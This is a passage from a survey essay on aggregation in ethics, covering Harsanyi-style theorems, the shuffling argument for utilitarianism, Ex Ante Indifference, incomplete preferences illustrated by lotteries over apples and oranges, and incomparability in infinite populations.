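The condition does not restrict the weights, however. Someone who always prefers the lottery with less total utility satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, with a weight of −1 for everyone. Pareto makes the weights positive, but they can still be unequal. With a weight of 1 for Ann and 4 each for Bob and Carol, (2, 2, 2) scores 18 and (9, 0, 0) scores 9. We need impartiality, and a way to compare different people's utilities, before the theorem implies that (9, 0, 0) is better.

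McCarthy and colleagues therefore distinguish Harsanyi's *social aggregation theorem*, which assumes no comparisons between people and yields a weighted sum, from his *utilitarian theorem*, which assumes such comparisons and yields an unweighted sum. Harsanyi presented the second as a mere corollary.

The shuffling argument rests on weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's. It replaces expected utility theory for society with Permutation Invariance and dominance, and it does not assume that all options are comparable.

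### Without expected utility theory

McCarthy and colleagues drop expected utility theory for individuals as well, and they do not assume that welfare can be represented by numbers. They show that, given three axioms, any ranking of individual prospects, even an incomplete one, is compatible with only one social ranking.

The axioms correspond to steps we can follow with Ann, Bob and Carol:

- *Two-Stage Anonymity* allows us to swap people's places within one part of a lottery while leaving the rest alone. We can think of (9, 0, 0) as a lottery with three equally likely results, all of them (9, 0, 0). If we give Bob the nine in one of these and Carol in another, we get the shuffle.
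- By Anteriority, the shuffle is as good as the shared draw.
- When everyone is sure to end up equally well off, society should rank lotteries as it would rank the prospects for a single person. So the shared draw is better than (2, 2, 2) exactly when a ⅓ chance of 9, and otherwise 0, is better for a person than a certain 2.

The choice between the two distributions now depends on how we treat one person's risk. If we are risk-neutral about welfare, a one-in-three chance of 9 is worth 3, which is more than a certain 2, so (9, 0, 0) is better. If we instead rank prospects by the expected square root of welfare, the chance scores 1 and the certain 2 scores about 1.41, so (2, 2, 2) is better.

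We can also violate independence, as Buchak's theory allows. Suppose we square the probability of getting the higher level, so that a ⅓ chance of 9 is worth ⅑ × 9 = 1. Then (2, 2, 2) is better again. This amounts to giving the worst-off, middle and best-off of the three people weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Weighting people by rank is usually considered a paradigm of egalitarianism.

So the axioms leave the choice between (9, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) open. McCarthy and colleagues show that the axioms are compatible even with apparently egalitarian rankings of riskless distributions. They call the resulting views "quasi utilitarian" because they are still indifferent to equality of both chances and results when lotteries are compared. They recommend reserving "utilitarian" for views that satisfy independence.

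If the ranking of individual prospects also satisfies independence, society must rank lotteries by expected total utility. The same follows, given some common background assumptions, if the social ranking respects stochastic dominance. But "utility" here means whatever represents the ranking of individual prospects. It could be the square root of welfare, in which case (2, 2, 2) still ranks above (9, 0, 0).

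### Two kinds of dominance

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), also avoid assuming expected utility theory for society or individuals. They rely on statewise dominance for society and stochastic dominance for individuals. Stochastic dominance for individuals means that if each person's prospect under one lottery stochastically dominates or is the same as their prospect under another, the first lottery is at least as good, and it is better if any person's prospect strictly dominates. This condition implies Anteriority.

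They first show that the two conditions make the ranking of certain distributions *separable*, which means that a comparison between two distributions does not depend on the welfare of people who have the same level in both. The rule with weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 is not separable. If Carol has 0, it ranks (2, 2, 0) above (1, 4, 0), by 8/9 to 7/9. If she has 10, it ranks (1, 4, 10) above (2, 2, 10), by 27/9 to 26/9. Now toss a fair coin:

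| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G | (1, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 10) |
| H | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 4, 10) |

The rule ranks H's outcome above G's on both heads and tails, so H is better by statewise dominance. But under both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of 1 or 2, Bob of 4 or 2, and Carol of 0 or 10, so G and H are equally good by Anteriority. An egalitarian whose ranking is not separable must therefore give up either statewise dominance or Anteriority.

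We can now extend the sum from riskless distributions to lotteries. Assume for simplicity that we can add welfare directly. Suppose a fair coin gives Ann and Bob (5, 3) on heads and (2, 6) on tails. Within each state only the total counts, so we can change this to (8, 0) on heads and (0, 8) on tails. Moving Bob's 8 from tails to heads does not affect his prospect, so the lottery is as good as (8, 8) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. That is as good as (16, 0) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. We can do the same with any lottery over equally likely states, so only the total over people and states matters.

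Their theorem for a fixed population of at least three people also assumes continuity, that any two certain distributions can be compared, and that a suitable level for any one person can make up for any gains or losses to the rest. It follows that we should apply an increasing function to each person's welfare level and maximise the expected sum of the results. Impartiality requires the function to be the same for everyone, but it does not require the function to be linear. Ex post prioritarianism is therefore again consistent with the assumptions, and so is its preference for (2, 2, 2).

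Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that Anteriority is controversial, because it makes "together" and "apart" equally good for two people who share a coin toss. In a second theorem, they let the population vary and weaken the condition on individuals. It now applies only to people who are certain to exist, only if everyone else is unaffected, and only if the same rearrangement of the states reveals the improvement for all of them. Here is their example, with two equally likely states:

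| Option | First state | Second state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann never exists, Bob 7 |
| G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann never exists, Bob 1 |

Nothing changes for Ann, while Bob's even chance of 9 or 1 dominates his even chance of 1 or 7. The condition therefore makes G better. Someone who maximises expected average welfare prefers F, by 4 to 3, and an egalitarian might too, since Ann and Bob are equal whenever both exist. The weaker condition doesn't apply to "together" and "apart", because we would have to rearrange the states differently for Ann and for Bob. But the axioms of the second theorem still jointly imply that those two lotteries are equally good. An egalitarian who accepts each axiom because none alone rules out a preference for "together" must therefore give up that preference or reject an axiom.

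### Whose prospects?

All these arguments assume that each person has one definite prospect. Mahtani objected that prospects depend on how we pick people out, and she gives an example in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020).

Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine. A patient who gets the whole dose will have welfare 10, a patient who gets half will have 4, and a patient who gets none will have 0. The receptionist reports that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones is running late. Penelope knows that one of them is Alice and the other is Belinda, but she thinks both pairings equally likely. This is each patient's expected welfare under two policies:

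| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dose to whoever arrives first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Going by first names, everyone expects more if Penelope gives the whole dose to the first arrival. Going by surnames, Ms Jones expects less.

Mahtani criticizes the ex ante Pareto principle, but Ex Ante Indifference has the same problem. If we identify people by first name, giving the dose to the first arrival is as good as (5, 5) for certain. If we identify them by surname, it is (10, 0) for certain. If we may use either set of names, (10, 0) seems as good as (5, 5).

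We can do this with almost any distribution. Suppose someone has rolled a die where we can't see it. Let "Pat" name Ann if it landed on 1 or 2, Bob if it landed on 3 or 4, and Carol if it landed on 5 or 6. Let "Quinn" and "Robin" name the other two, assigned so that each name is equally likely to belong to any of the three. If we give Ann the nine, then Pat, Quinn and Robin each have an expected welfare of 3, so (9, 0, 0) is as good as (3, 3, 3). This is the shuffling argument with names shuffled instead of welfare, and it needs neither dominance nor Permutation Invariance. Mahtani concludes that if one suitable set of names is enough, the Pareto principle amounts to utilitarianism. She thinks that reading is uncharitable, since the principle's appeal comes from concern for each person separately.

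She prefers to require that a policy be better under every set of names. If we read Ex Ante Indifference the same way, it no longer applies to the shuffle and (3, 3, 3), because "the person who gets the nine" expects 9 under the shuffle and 3 under (3, 3, 3). It still applies to the shared draw and (3, 3, 3), since names make no difference when everyone has the same welfare. The shuffling argument then fails at Anteriority, the step Fleurbaey rejects. Ex post prioritarians still have a problem, because they may prefer (0.3, 0.3) for certain to "together", which gives each person an expected ½ under any names.

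The stricter reading gives up some plausible judgements, as another of her examples illustrates. Neil has 15 whatever happens. Martha can have 4 for certain, or an even chance of 9 or 0. Only Martha is affected and she expects more from the gamble, so the gamble seems better. But the description "Neil if Martha would win, Martha if she would lose" also picks out a person, who expects (15 + 0)/2 = 7.5 from the gamble and (15 + 4)/2 = 9.5 from the safe option. So the principle no longer favours the gamble. Mahtani accepts this result, and points out that it gives egalitarians and prioritarians less to explain away. The stricter reading also means that the principle rarely applies unless everyone's fortunes are identical.

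The natural reply is to fix the people first. In a lottery as defined earlier, each place in the list belongs to the same person in every outcome, and a single set of probabilities covers all the outcomes, so Ann's expected welfare is one definite number. "The person who gets the nine" has no place in the list because it refers to Ann in one outcome and Bob in another.

Mahtani objects that choosing which names to hold fixed is itself a moral choice. We can't insist on proper names, since anyone can introduce a name like "Pat". We can't insist on the people we know best either, because Penelope might learn far more about Ms Smith than about Alice. The objection is strong when the probabilities express someone's ignorance of who is who, as Penelope's do, but weaker for objective chances. Before anyone throws a fair die to decide who gets the nine units, Ann has a ⅓ chance of getting them,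 even if she will in fact get them. The shuffle is an imaginary lottery, so we can stipulate that a fair die decides it and that everyone knows who Ann, Bob and Carol are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the Pareto principle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). They argue that the principle can survive Mahtani's puzzle, which can be solved in a similar way to a standard solution for an analogous puzzle in the logic of knowledge. They also argue that the damage to welfare economics would be limited even if the puzzle had no solution.

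### Utilitarianism, or a reason to reject the principle?

The shuffling argument is valid, so anyone who is sure that (2, 2, 2) is at least as good as (9, 0, 0) has to reject a premise. The utilitarian position gets harder to defend as the population grows. With a million people, the same reasoning implies that it is better for Ann to have 2,000,001 units and everyone else 0 than for everyone to have 2, because shuffling gives each person an expected 2.000001 units.

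How much this should worry us depends on what the numbers measure. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, then Ann, Bob and Carol would each rather have a ⅓ chance of 9 than get 2 for certain. Our intuitions may not take this into account, since we can easily picture 9 and 2 as amounts of money. Risk neutrality also holds by construction on this scale, so a critic has to reject Anteriority or dominance, and we have seen the problems with rejecting either.

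Even so, the preference all three have for a ⅓ chance of 9 supports the shuffle more directly than it supports (9, 0, 0). Bob and Carol might gladly enter a draw for the nine units, but they have no such reason to accept an arrangement in which Ann simply gets them. The utilitarian has to say that the draw makes no difference, which is the same dispute as the one over Diamond's coin toss.

If welfare has a scale of its own, the argument counts more against Ex Ante Indifference than for utilitarianism. Risk neutrality is then the premise with the least support, and someone who drops it can keep Anteriority, dominance and the preference for (2, 2, 2), as ex post prioritarians do. The theorems that don't assume expected utility theory give us good reason to add something up, but no reason to think that 9 for Ann counts four and a half times as much as 2. Goodman and Lederman suggest that an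 egalitarian counterpart to their theorem would need a weaker treatment of uncertainty, presumably one that allows for risk aversion.

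## Apples and oranges: a lottery over goods that cannot always be compared

Most of the rankings so far covered every pair of outcomes. Ex Ante Indifference raises a new problem for someone who can't always compare two outcomes, even when only one person and two goods are involved.

Lederman describes a consumer of apples and oranges, whom we can call Ann. An outcome now lists how many apples and how many oranges she gains or loses, so (0, 0) means that she keeps what she has. She prefers more of either fruit if she loses none of the other, but she has no preference about some trades. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, (4, −2). The same is true of trading two apples for four oranges, (−2, 4). She isn't indifferent either. If she were indifferent between (4, −2) and (0, 0), a fifth apple would make her prefer the trade, but she also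 has no preference between (5, −2) and (0, 0). Economists call preferences like hers *incomplete*.

A fair coin now gives Ann (4, −2) on heads and (−2, 4) on tails. Lederman calls a lottery of this kind the Hard Game in *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), where the goods are toys instead of fruit. Ann's expected gain is one apple and one orange. By Ex Ante Indifference, the Hard Game is as good as (1, 1) for certain, which she prefers to (0, 0), so she should prefer the Hard Game to what she has. But however the coin lands, she will get an outcome that she does not prefer to what she has.

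### Negative Dominance

The objection relies on a principle Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*: if someone prefers lottery F to lottery G, then they prefer some possible result of F to some possible result of G. Keeping (0, 0) counts as a lottery with only one result. Since Ann prefers neither result of the Hard Game to (0, 0), Negative Dominance implies that she does not prefer the Hard Game to (0, 0). But Ex Ante Indifference and Pareto together imply that she does. So the three principles are inconsistent for anyone with Ann's preferences.

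Negative Dominance is uncontroversial for people who can compare everything. If they prefer no result of F to any result of G, they find every result of G at least as good as every result of F, and hardly anyone would recommend F. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ann, who can lack a preference for (4, −2) over (0, 0) without finding (0, 0) at least as good, so Negative Dominance needs a separate defence for people like her.

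Lederman gives two arguments for it. First, if someone doesn't care about gambling as such, only a preference for something a lottery might yield could explain her preferring the lottery. Second, suppose Ann is offered (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4), and may reasonably pick any of them. If we replaced this offer with a choice between keeping what she has, (0, 0), and tossing a coin for the other two, it would be strange if she had to choose the coin. Lederman exempts people who enjoy tossing coins or want to be spared a decision, since they do care about gambling as such.

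### Which values occur together

In the Easy Game, Ann gets (4, 4) on heads and (−2, −2) on tails. The expected value is again (1, 1), so by Ex Ante Indifference the Easy Game and the Hard Game are equally good. But in the Hard Game a gain in one fruit always comes with a loss of the other, while in the Easy Game she gains both or loses both. Expected value does not reflect this difference, and Lederman thinks Ann could reasonably prefer the Easy Game to (0, 0) without also preferring the Hard Game to (0, 0).

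The two games have the same structure as "together" and "apart", the lotteries in which Ann and Bob win together or separately. Ann has an even chance of 4 or −2 apples in both games, and the same is true of oranges. So the counterpart of Anteriority for goods implies that the games are equally good, even without risk neutrality. Anyone who accepts it and prefers the Easy Game to (0, 0), as even a moderately cautious person might, must also prefer the Hard Game to (0, 0), and that preference violates Negative Dominance.

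This suggests a compromise. Ann could be risk-neutral about apples and oranges separately but drop the counterpart of Anteriority, so she can treat the Hard Game and the Easy Game differently. Bacchus and Grove's agent, who values wealth more when healthy, has this combination of attitudes.

### Gambles on one fruit at a time

Lederman calls the weaker principle *Unidimensional Expectations*. Under this principle, a lottery whose possible results differ in only one attribute is as good as its expected outcome. For example, an even chance of gaining or losing two apples is as good as (0, 0). The principle does not apply to the Hard Game, whose results differ in both fruits. It is hard to reject in Ann's case, because someone who values each extra apple equally and is neutral about risk will evaluate gambles on apples this way.

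The compromise fails if Ann also satisfies independence. Lederman's proof uses lotteries with four equally likely results:

| Lottery | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Improved | (2, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |

1. An even chance of (2, 0) or (−2, 0) is as good as (0, 0), by Unidimensional Expectations. So is an even chance of (0, 2) or (0, −2). By independence, tossing a coin to decide which of these two gambles Ann faces is also as good as (0, 0). That is the original lottery.
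2. The improved lottery adds two oranges to the second result and two apples to the fourth. Ann prefers both changes, so by independence she prefers the improved lottery to the original, and therefore to (0, 0).
3. In the improved lottery, the second and third results both include a gain of two oranges. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of these two results is as good as (−1, 2). Similarly, an even chance of the first and fourth results is as good as (2, −1). By independence, the improved lottery is as good as an even chance of (−1, 2) or (2, −1).

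So Ann must prefer a coin toss between (−1, 2) and (2, −1) to (0, 0). If she has no preference about trading one piece of fruit for two of the other kind, preferring the coin toss violates Negative Dominance. If we start with gains and losses of four instead of two, every number doubles and the final lottery is the Hard Game.

Lederman first proves this for someone who never has a preference about a trade, however favourable. That is unrealistic, since most people would give up an orange for a hundred apples, but the proof also works without that assumption. Suppose Ann thinks an apple is worth between a third of an orange and three oranges, and prefers one option to another only if it is better at every rate in that range. She will give up one orange for four apples, which are worth at least 1⅓ oranges. But she has no preference about giving up one orange for two apples, which may be worth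 only ⅔ of an orange, or about giving up one apple for two oranges, so the proof applies to her.

The argument also works without risk neutrality. In a more general version, Lederman assumes only that each gamble on one fruit is as good as some certain amount between its best and worst results, and that for any three amounts, some gamble between the highest and lowest is as good as the middle one. Ann can then be cautious and value each extra apple less than the last.

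So giving up Ex Ante Indifference is not enough to resolve the conflict. Someone who accepts incomplete preferences like Ann's and the modest assumptions about single goods must reject either independence or Negative Dominance. People face the same choice if they think that a life can be good in several ways, such as through achievement and happiness, and that some trade-offs between these make a life neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

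### Giving up independence

Lederman shows that we can keep Negative Dominance if we give up independence. He calls a lottery "good" if Ann can compare any two of its possible results. The Easy Game is good in this sense, because she prefers (4, 4) to (−2, −2), but the Hard Game is not. Under his axiom of *Good Expectations*, every good lottery is as good as its expected outcome. He proves that this axiom, stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance are consistent, even for someone who has no preference about any trade.

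The proof works mainly because the results of a good lottery can be ranked so that each contains at least as much of both fruits as the one below it. The expected outcome therefore lies between the worst result and the best. For example, an equal chance of (0, 0), (0, 3) or (3, 3) has the expected outcome (1, 2), which is better than (0, 0) and worse than (3, 3). So if Ann prefers one good lottery to another because its expected outcome is better, she must prefer the best result of the first to the worst result of the second, as Negative Dominance requires.

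Stochastic dominance needs a more careful definition when some outcomes are incomparable, a point Lederman takes from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell. Let F have a 70% chance of (2, 2) and a 30% chance of (0, 0), and let G have an equal chance of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2). F has a 70% chance of a result at least as good as (2, 0), while G's chance is only ⅔, and the same is true for (0, 2). F therefore dominates G by the usual definition, even though it has a 30% chance of (0, 0), which is worse than anything G can yield. To avoid this, Lederman says that one lottery dominates another only if we can divide both into equally likely pieces and pair them up so that each piece of the first is at least as good as its partner in the second, and at least one is better. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) also discusses this condition.

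The theory still allows independence when Ann can compare all the results involved, but it rejects the first and third steps of the proof. In the first step, for example, she finds each of the two gambles as good as (0, 0), but she doesn't find a coin toss between them as good as (0, 0). Rejecting either step alone would avoid the conflict, and Lederman leaves open whether a theory as strong as this one can keep the first step.

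He is not satisfied with the theory, because he cannot explain why independence should fail here. Since Allais, people who reject independence have usually done so to allow for risk aversion. But they typically regard risk aversion as permissible, not required, so they have no objection to a risk-neutral person who satisfies independence. A defender of Negative Dominance has to explain why Ann, who is risk-neutral, must violate independence.

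Repeated games add to the difficulty. Suppose Ann can play the Hard Game 100 times. She has no preference about any single round, so it seems she may decline every one. But if she plays them all, she gains both fruits as long as between 34 and 66 of the tosses land heads, and the chance of that is better than 99.9%. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer playing all 100 rounds to playing none, and she surely should. She may therefore turn down, one at a time, every round of a package she prefers to have. She can avoid this by committing to the whole package, but then she has a reason to play each round that does not come from preferring either of its results.

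### Keeping independence

The more common approach is to keep independence and represent Ann's preferences by a set of utility functions. She prefers one lottery to another if it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose the set contains every function of the form (a × apples) + (b × oranges), with a and b positive. The results of the Hard Game have utilities 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a, and either can be positive or negative, depending on a and b. But their average is a + b, which is always positive. So every function ranks the lottery above (0, 0), even though the functions differ on whether each result is better than (0, 0).

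Someone who uses a set of utility functions, always prefers more fruit and satisfies Unidimensional Expectations must accept Ex Ante Indifference in full. Unidimensional Expectations makes each function a straight line in apples when the number of oranges is fixed. If the slope depended on the number of oranges, two of these lines would cross. On one side of the crossing, more oranges would mean lower utility, which contradicts the preference for more fruit. So the slope must be the same for any number of oranges, and each utility function is a weighted sum of apples and oranges.

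Bacchus and Grove's agent avoids this conclusion because health and wealth run only from 0 to 1, so the lines never extend far enough to cross. Limiting how much fruit Ann can gain or lose might therefore let her reject Ex Ante Indifference and keep independence. But it would not let her keep Negative Dominance, because the proof with four results only uses gains and losses of up to two.

Lederman objects that this approach requires Ann to care about more than what a lottery might yield. He suggests that this could be reasonable if one of the two results really is better for her than (0, 0) but it is indeterminate which. If an apple is worth more than half an orange, then (4, −2) is better than (0, 0), and if it is worth less than two oranges, then (−2, 4) is better. At least one of these conditions holds at any rate of exchange, so Ann can be sure that the Hard Game might yield something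 better than (0, 0), although neither result is determinately better. This explanation assumes a complete ranking in the background, which many people who accept incomplete preferences deny.

Independence and Negative Dominance are compatible if we give up Unidimensional Expectations. Lederman shows this with the set of all utility functions that never decrease when Ann gets more fruit. Some of these functions represent extreme caution and others extreme boldness, so they rarely agree on how to rank lotteries. As a result, Ann would have no preference between keeping what she has and an even chance of gaining 100 apples or losing one. This is a serious drawback, since she knows exactly how much she likes apples.

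### Limiting which options are incomparable

The conflict also depends on which options Ann cannot compare with (0, 0). She cannot compare (4, −2) or (−2, 4) with it, but she prefers their midpoint, (1, 1), to (0, 0). She could not have this preference if the options she cannot compare with (0, 0) formed a *convex* region, one that contains every point between any two of its points.

Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, develop a theory that leads to convexity for lotteries. They represent the value of an option by an interval of utilities instead of a single number. If one interval lies wholly above another, the first option is preferred, and if they overlap there is no preference. An earlier working paper, *How vague can one be?* (2004), used a utility function and a "vagueness function". Under one of their axioms, if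 someone has no preference between lotteries A and B, and none between C and D, then they also have no preference between a mixture of A and C and a mixture of B and D in the same proportion.

Convexity is hard to accept for two goods. If Ann has no preference about (4, −2) and none about (−2, 4), convexity implies that she has none about (1, 1), even though it gives her more of both fruits. To avoid this, she would have to be undecided about giving up oranges for apples but never about giving up apples for oranges, and nothing in the case suggests such an asymmetry.

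The axiom also conflicts with stochastic dominance. An even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is clearly better than an even chance of (−2, 3) or (3, −2), since each outcome has one more piece of fruit. But Ann has no preference between (−2, 4) and (3, −2), or between (4, −2) and (−2, 3), so the axiom implies that she has none between the lotteries. Negative Dominance does not imply this, because she prefers (−2, 4) to (−2, 3).

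The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed a puzzle of this kind in 2010. It turns on a principle he called Recognition: Ann may choose either of two options if in no state does she prefer what one yields to what the other yields. Lederman objects that this conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations even without independence:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble on apples | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
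| Gamble on oranges | (0, −2) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

On heads, the gamble on oranges leaves Ann with four more apples and two fewer oranges than the gamble on apples. On tails, it leaves her with four fewer apples and four more oranges. If she has no preference about either difference, she may choose the gamble on apples under Hare's principle. But each gamble involves only one fruit, and the gamble on oranges is worth one orange more in expectation. Preferring it is again consistent with Negative Dominance, because she prefers gaining four oranges, (0, 4), to losing four apples, (−4, 0).

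### An argument against incomparability

Perhaps the problem is incomplete preferences themselves. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue for a similar conclusion about the value of lives and outcomes in *Share the Sugar* (2024), revised in 2025 as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.

Suppose that an artist's life, A, and a banker's life, B, are incomparable, and that a slightly better-paid artist's life, A⁺, is still incomparable with B. A fair coin determines the lives of Ann and Bob:

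| Lottery | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (A, B) | (B, A) |
| Second | (A⁺, A) | (B, B) |

Bob has an even chance of A or B in both lotteries. Ann has an even chance of A or B in the first and of A⁺ or B in the second, so her prospect in the second dominates her prospect in the first. Tarsney and colleagues rely on *Personal Good*, which applies stochastic dominance to individuals' prospects only when nobody's chance of existing changes. By this principle, the second lottery is better.

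Between any result of the first lottery and any result of the second, one person's life changes from an artist's to a banker's or the reverse, and the other person's life improves slightly at most. If A and B are incomparable, it seems that outcomes that differ in this way are incomparable too. So no result of the second lottery is better than any result of the first, and by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case against the view that lives can be incomparable.

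One might object that (A⁺, A) is better than (A, B), because it is better for Ann and not worse for Bob. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this reasoning leads to a cycle. It ranks (A⁺, B) above (A, A⁺), (A, A⁺) above (B⁺, A), (B⁺, A) above (B, B⁺), and (B, B⁺) above (A⁺, B).

This argument assumes less about risk than the argument about fruit, because it does not use independence, risk neutrality or numbers for how good a life is. A second version replaces Ann and Bob with two groups and the lives with distributions of welfare. It applies to people who can compare any two lives but not every pair of distributions, for example because they see no exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's. This version assumes that some pairs of distributions remain incomparable whatever happens to everyone else.

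Ex post egalitarians already reject both Personal Good and Anteriority. That doesn't help much here, because we can slightly worsen one of the lives in the first lottery instead of improving one in the second. The second lottery then always gives Ann and Bob the same life, and Personal Good still favours it.

Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would do better to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. Under this principle, F is better than G only if, for every permissible way of filling the gaps in the ranking, some result of F is better than some result of G. These results may differ from case to case. The second lottery passes this test because (A⁺, A) is better than (A, B) if we make A at least as good as B, and (B, B) is better than (A, B) if we make B better than A. The Hard Game also passes, since at every exchange rate one of its results is better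 than (0, 0).

One can also doubt that principles about lotteries should settle whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's. Lederman observes that it may be hard to say which of two casino bets is worth more, or there may be no answer, but this does not make it any harder to compare two bundles of dollar bills. Similarly, the ranking of lotteries might be badly behaved without casting doubt on the ranking of outcomes. He therefore takes his own puzzle as only weak evidence against incomparability. There are also independent reasons to accept some incomparability, especially between infinite populations, where any complete ranking would have to be arbitrary in ways that no finite description could capture.

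When the attributes are people, defenders of Ex Ante Indifference have a further reason to reject Negative Dominance. If the Hard Game determined Ann's and Bob's welfare instead of one person's fruit, each of them would expect to gain 1. Someone who cares fundamentally about each person separately could favour the game for Ann's sake and for Bob's, even if neither possible result is better overall. Lederman points out that this reason does not apply to abstract dimensions of value, which have no interests. The Hard Game is therefore a stronger objection to Ex Ante Indifference about goods than about people's welfare.

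## Infinitely many people and a lottery with finitely many outcomes

Ann could not compare some bundles of fruit because she had no exchange rate between apples and oranges. But if there are infinitely many people, some distributions of welfare are incomparable even though everyone's welfare is measured on one scale and counts equally.

Economists have studied infinite populations since 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked how much a society should save for an endless series of generations. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, points out that the universe may contain infinitely many people. Measurements of its curvature are consistent with infinite space, and the theory of eternal inflation implies infinitely many regions where life could arise.

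Suppose the population is countably infinite, so we could number everyone 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose also that it contains three infinite groups, A, B and C, with no members in common. Let "1 for A" be the distribution in which everyone in A has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Its total welfare is infinite, and so is that of "2 for A", although Pareto implies that 2 for A is better. So we can't rank these distributions by their totals.

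### One unit for A or one unit for B

Askell showed that Pareto and Permutation Invariance make 1 for A and 1 for B incomparable. Goodman and Lederman give the proof in this form:

1. Suppose that 1 for A is better than 1 for B. Pair each member of A with a member of B, leaving nobody out, and swap the two people in each pair. By Permutation Invariance, 1 for B is then better than 1 for A, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that 1 for B is not better than 1 for A.
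2. Suppose that they are equally good. Remove one person from A and call the remaining group A⁻. By Pareto, 1 for A is better than 1 for A⁻, so 1 for B is also better than 1 for A⁻. But A⁻ is still infinite, so we can pair its members with the members of B and swap them. By Permutation Invariance, 1 for A⁻ is then better than 1 for B, which is again a contradiction.

The second step fails in a finite population, because A⁻ would have one fewer member than B, so someone in B would have no partner.

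It may seem more natural to call the two distributions equally good, since they differ only in who gets the units, but the principle behind this view contradicts Pareto here. That principle is *Anonymity*, on which rearranging who has which welfare level never makes a distribution better or worse. We can turn 1 for A into 1 for A⁻ by rearranging people, so Anonymity implies that they are equally good, while Pareto implies that 1 for A is better. Permutation Invariance avoids this problem because it applies the same rearrangement to both distributions.

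Goodman (2025), in *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous*, proves that this escape requires accepting that some distributions are incomparable. Any ranking that compares every pair of distributions and satisfies Permutation Invariance also satisfies Anonymity, so it violates Pareto.

### Keeping a complete ranking

Anyone who wants to compare every pair therefore has to give up Permutation Invariance or Pareto. One option is to require impartiality only when we rearrange finitely many people. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) proves that some complete rankings satisfy this weaker condition and Pareto, and that they rank one distribution above the other in almost every pair. But Goodman and Lederman report earlier proofs that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions.

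Economists have also proposed rankings that we can describe, such as the *overtaking criterion*. We number the people and add up their values in order. One distribution is better than another if its running total is higher from some point on. Suppose persons 1, 3, 5 and so on have 1 in the first distribution, persons 4, 6, 8 and so on have 1 in the second, and everyone else has 0. The first distribution's total is always higher, so it is better by this criterion. But the ranking can reverse if we number the same people differently.

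The numbering might seem natural if the people are successive generations, but Ramsey thought that a generation's place in time should not matter. If infinitely many people live at the same time, they have no natural order.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. This approach keeps Pareto, but rearranging infinitely many people can change the value of a distribution. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, if there are enough possible welfare levels, no ranking that gives every distribution an ordinary real number satisfies both Pareto and impartiality about finite rearrangements. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) keeps real numbers and weakens Pareto.

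Askell thinks that giving up Permutation Invariance is worse than accepting incomparability, because which distribution is better would then depend partly on who particular people are. Her objection is convincing for groups like A and B, whose members are alike except in who they are. The only thing that could make 1 for A better than 1 for B is that it favours those particular people.

### Two units for A or one unit for C

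Askell extends the argument to distributions with more than two welfare levels. In one of her examples, P gives 1 to everyone in A, 3 to everyone in B and 7 to everyone in C, while Q gives them 7, 4 and 1. We divide A into two infinite halves and swap the second half with C:

| Distribution | A, first half | A, second half | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
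| P after the swap | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Q after the swap | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Suppose P is at least as good as Q, and let P* and Q* be P and Q after the swap. By Pareto, Q is better than P*. By Permutation Invariance, P* is at least as good as Q*. By Pareto again, Q* is better than P. P would then be better than itself, which is impossible, so P is not at least as good as Q. Another rearrangement shows that Q is not at least as good as P.

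This method works only if some rearrangement produces a distribution that Pareto can compare with the original ones. Askell notes that it does not apply if, in one distribution, infinitely many people have 4 and infinitely many have 1, and in the other, infinitely many have 3 and infinitely many have 2. However we rearrange the first distribution, some people in it will have more than anyone in the second, and others will have less than anyone in the second.

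The choice between 2 for A and 1 for C raises the same difficulty. 1 for C can't be at least as good as 2 for A, because 2 for A is better than 1 for A, and so 1 for C would also be better than 1 for A. 2 for A may be better, since we can pair each member of C with a member of A who gets twice as much. But we can also match each member of A with three members of C, who get 3 between them, so matching doesn't settle the question.

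Goodman and Lederman settle it with a coin toss. Suppose that 2 for A is at least as good as 1 for C.

1. If we swap A and B, nothing changes for C. So by Permutation Invariance, 2 for B is also at least as good as 1 for C.
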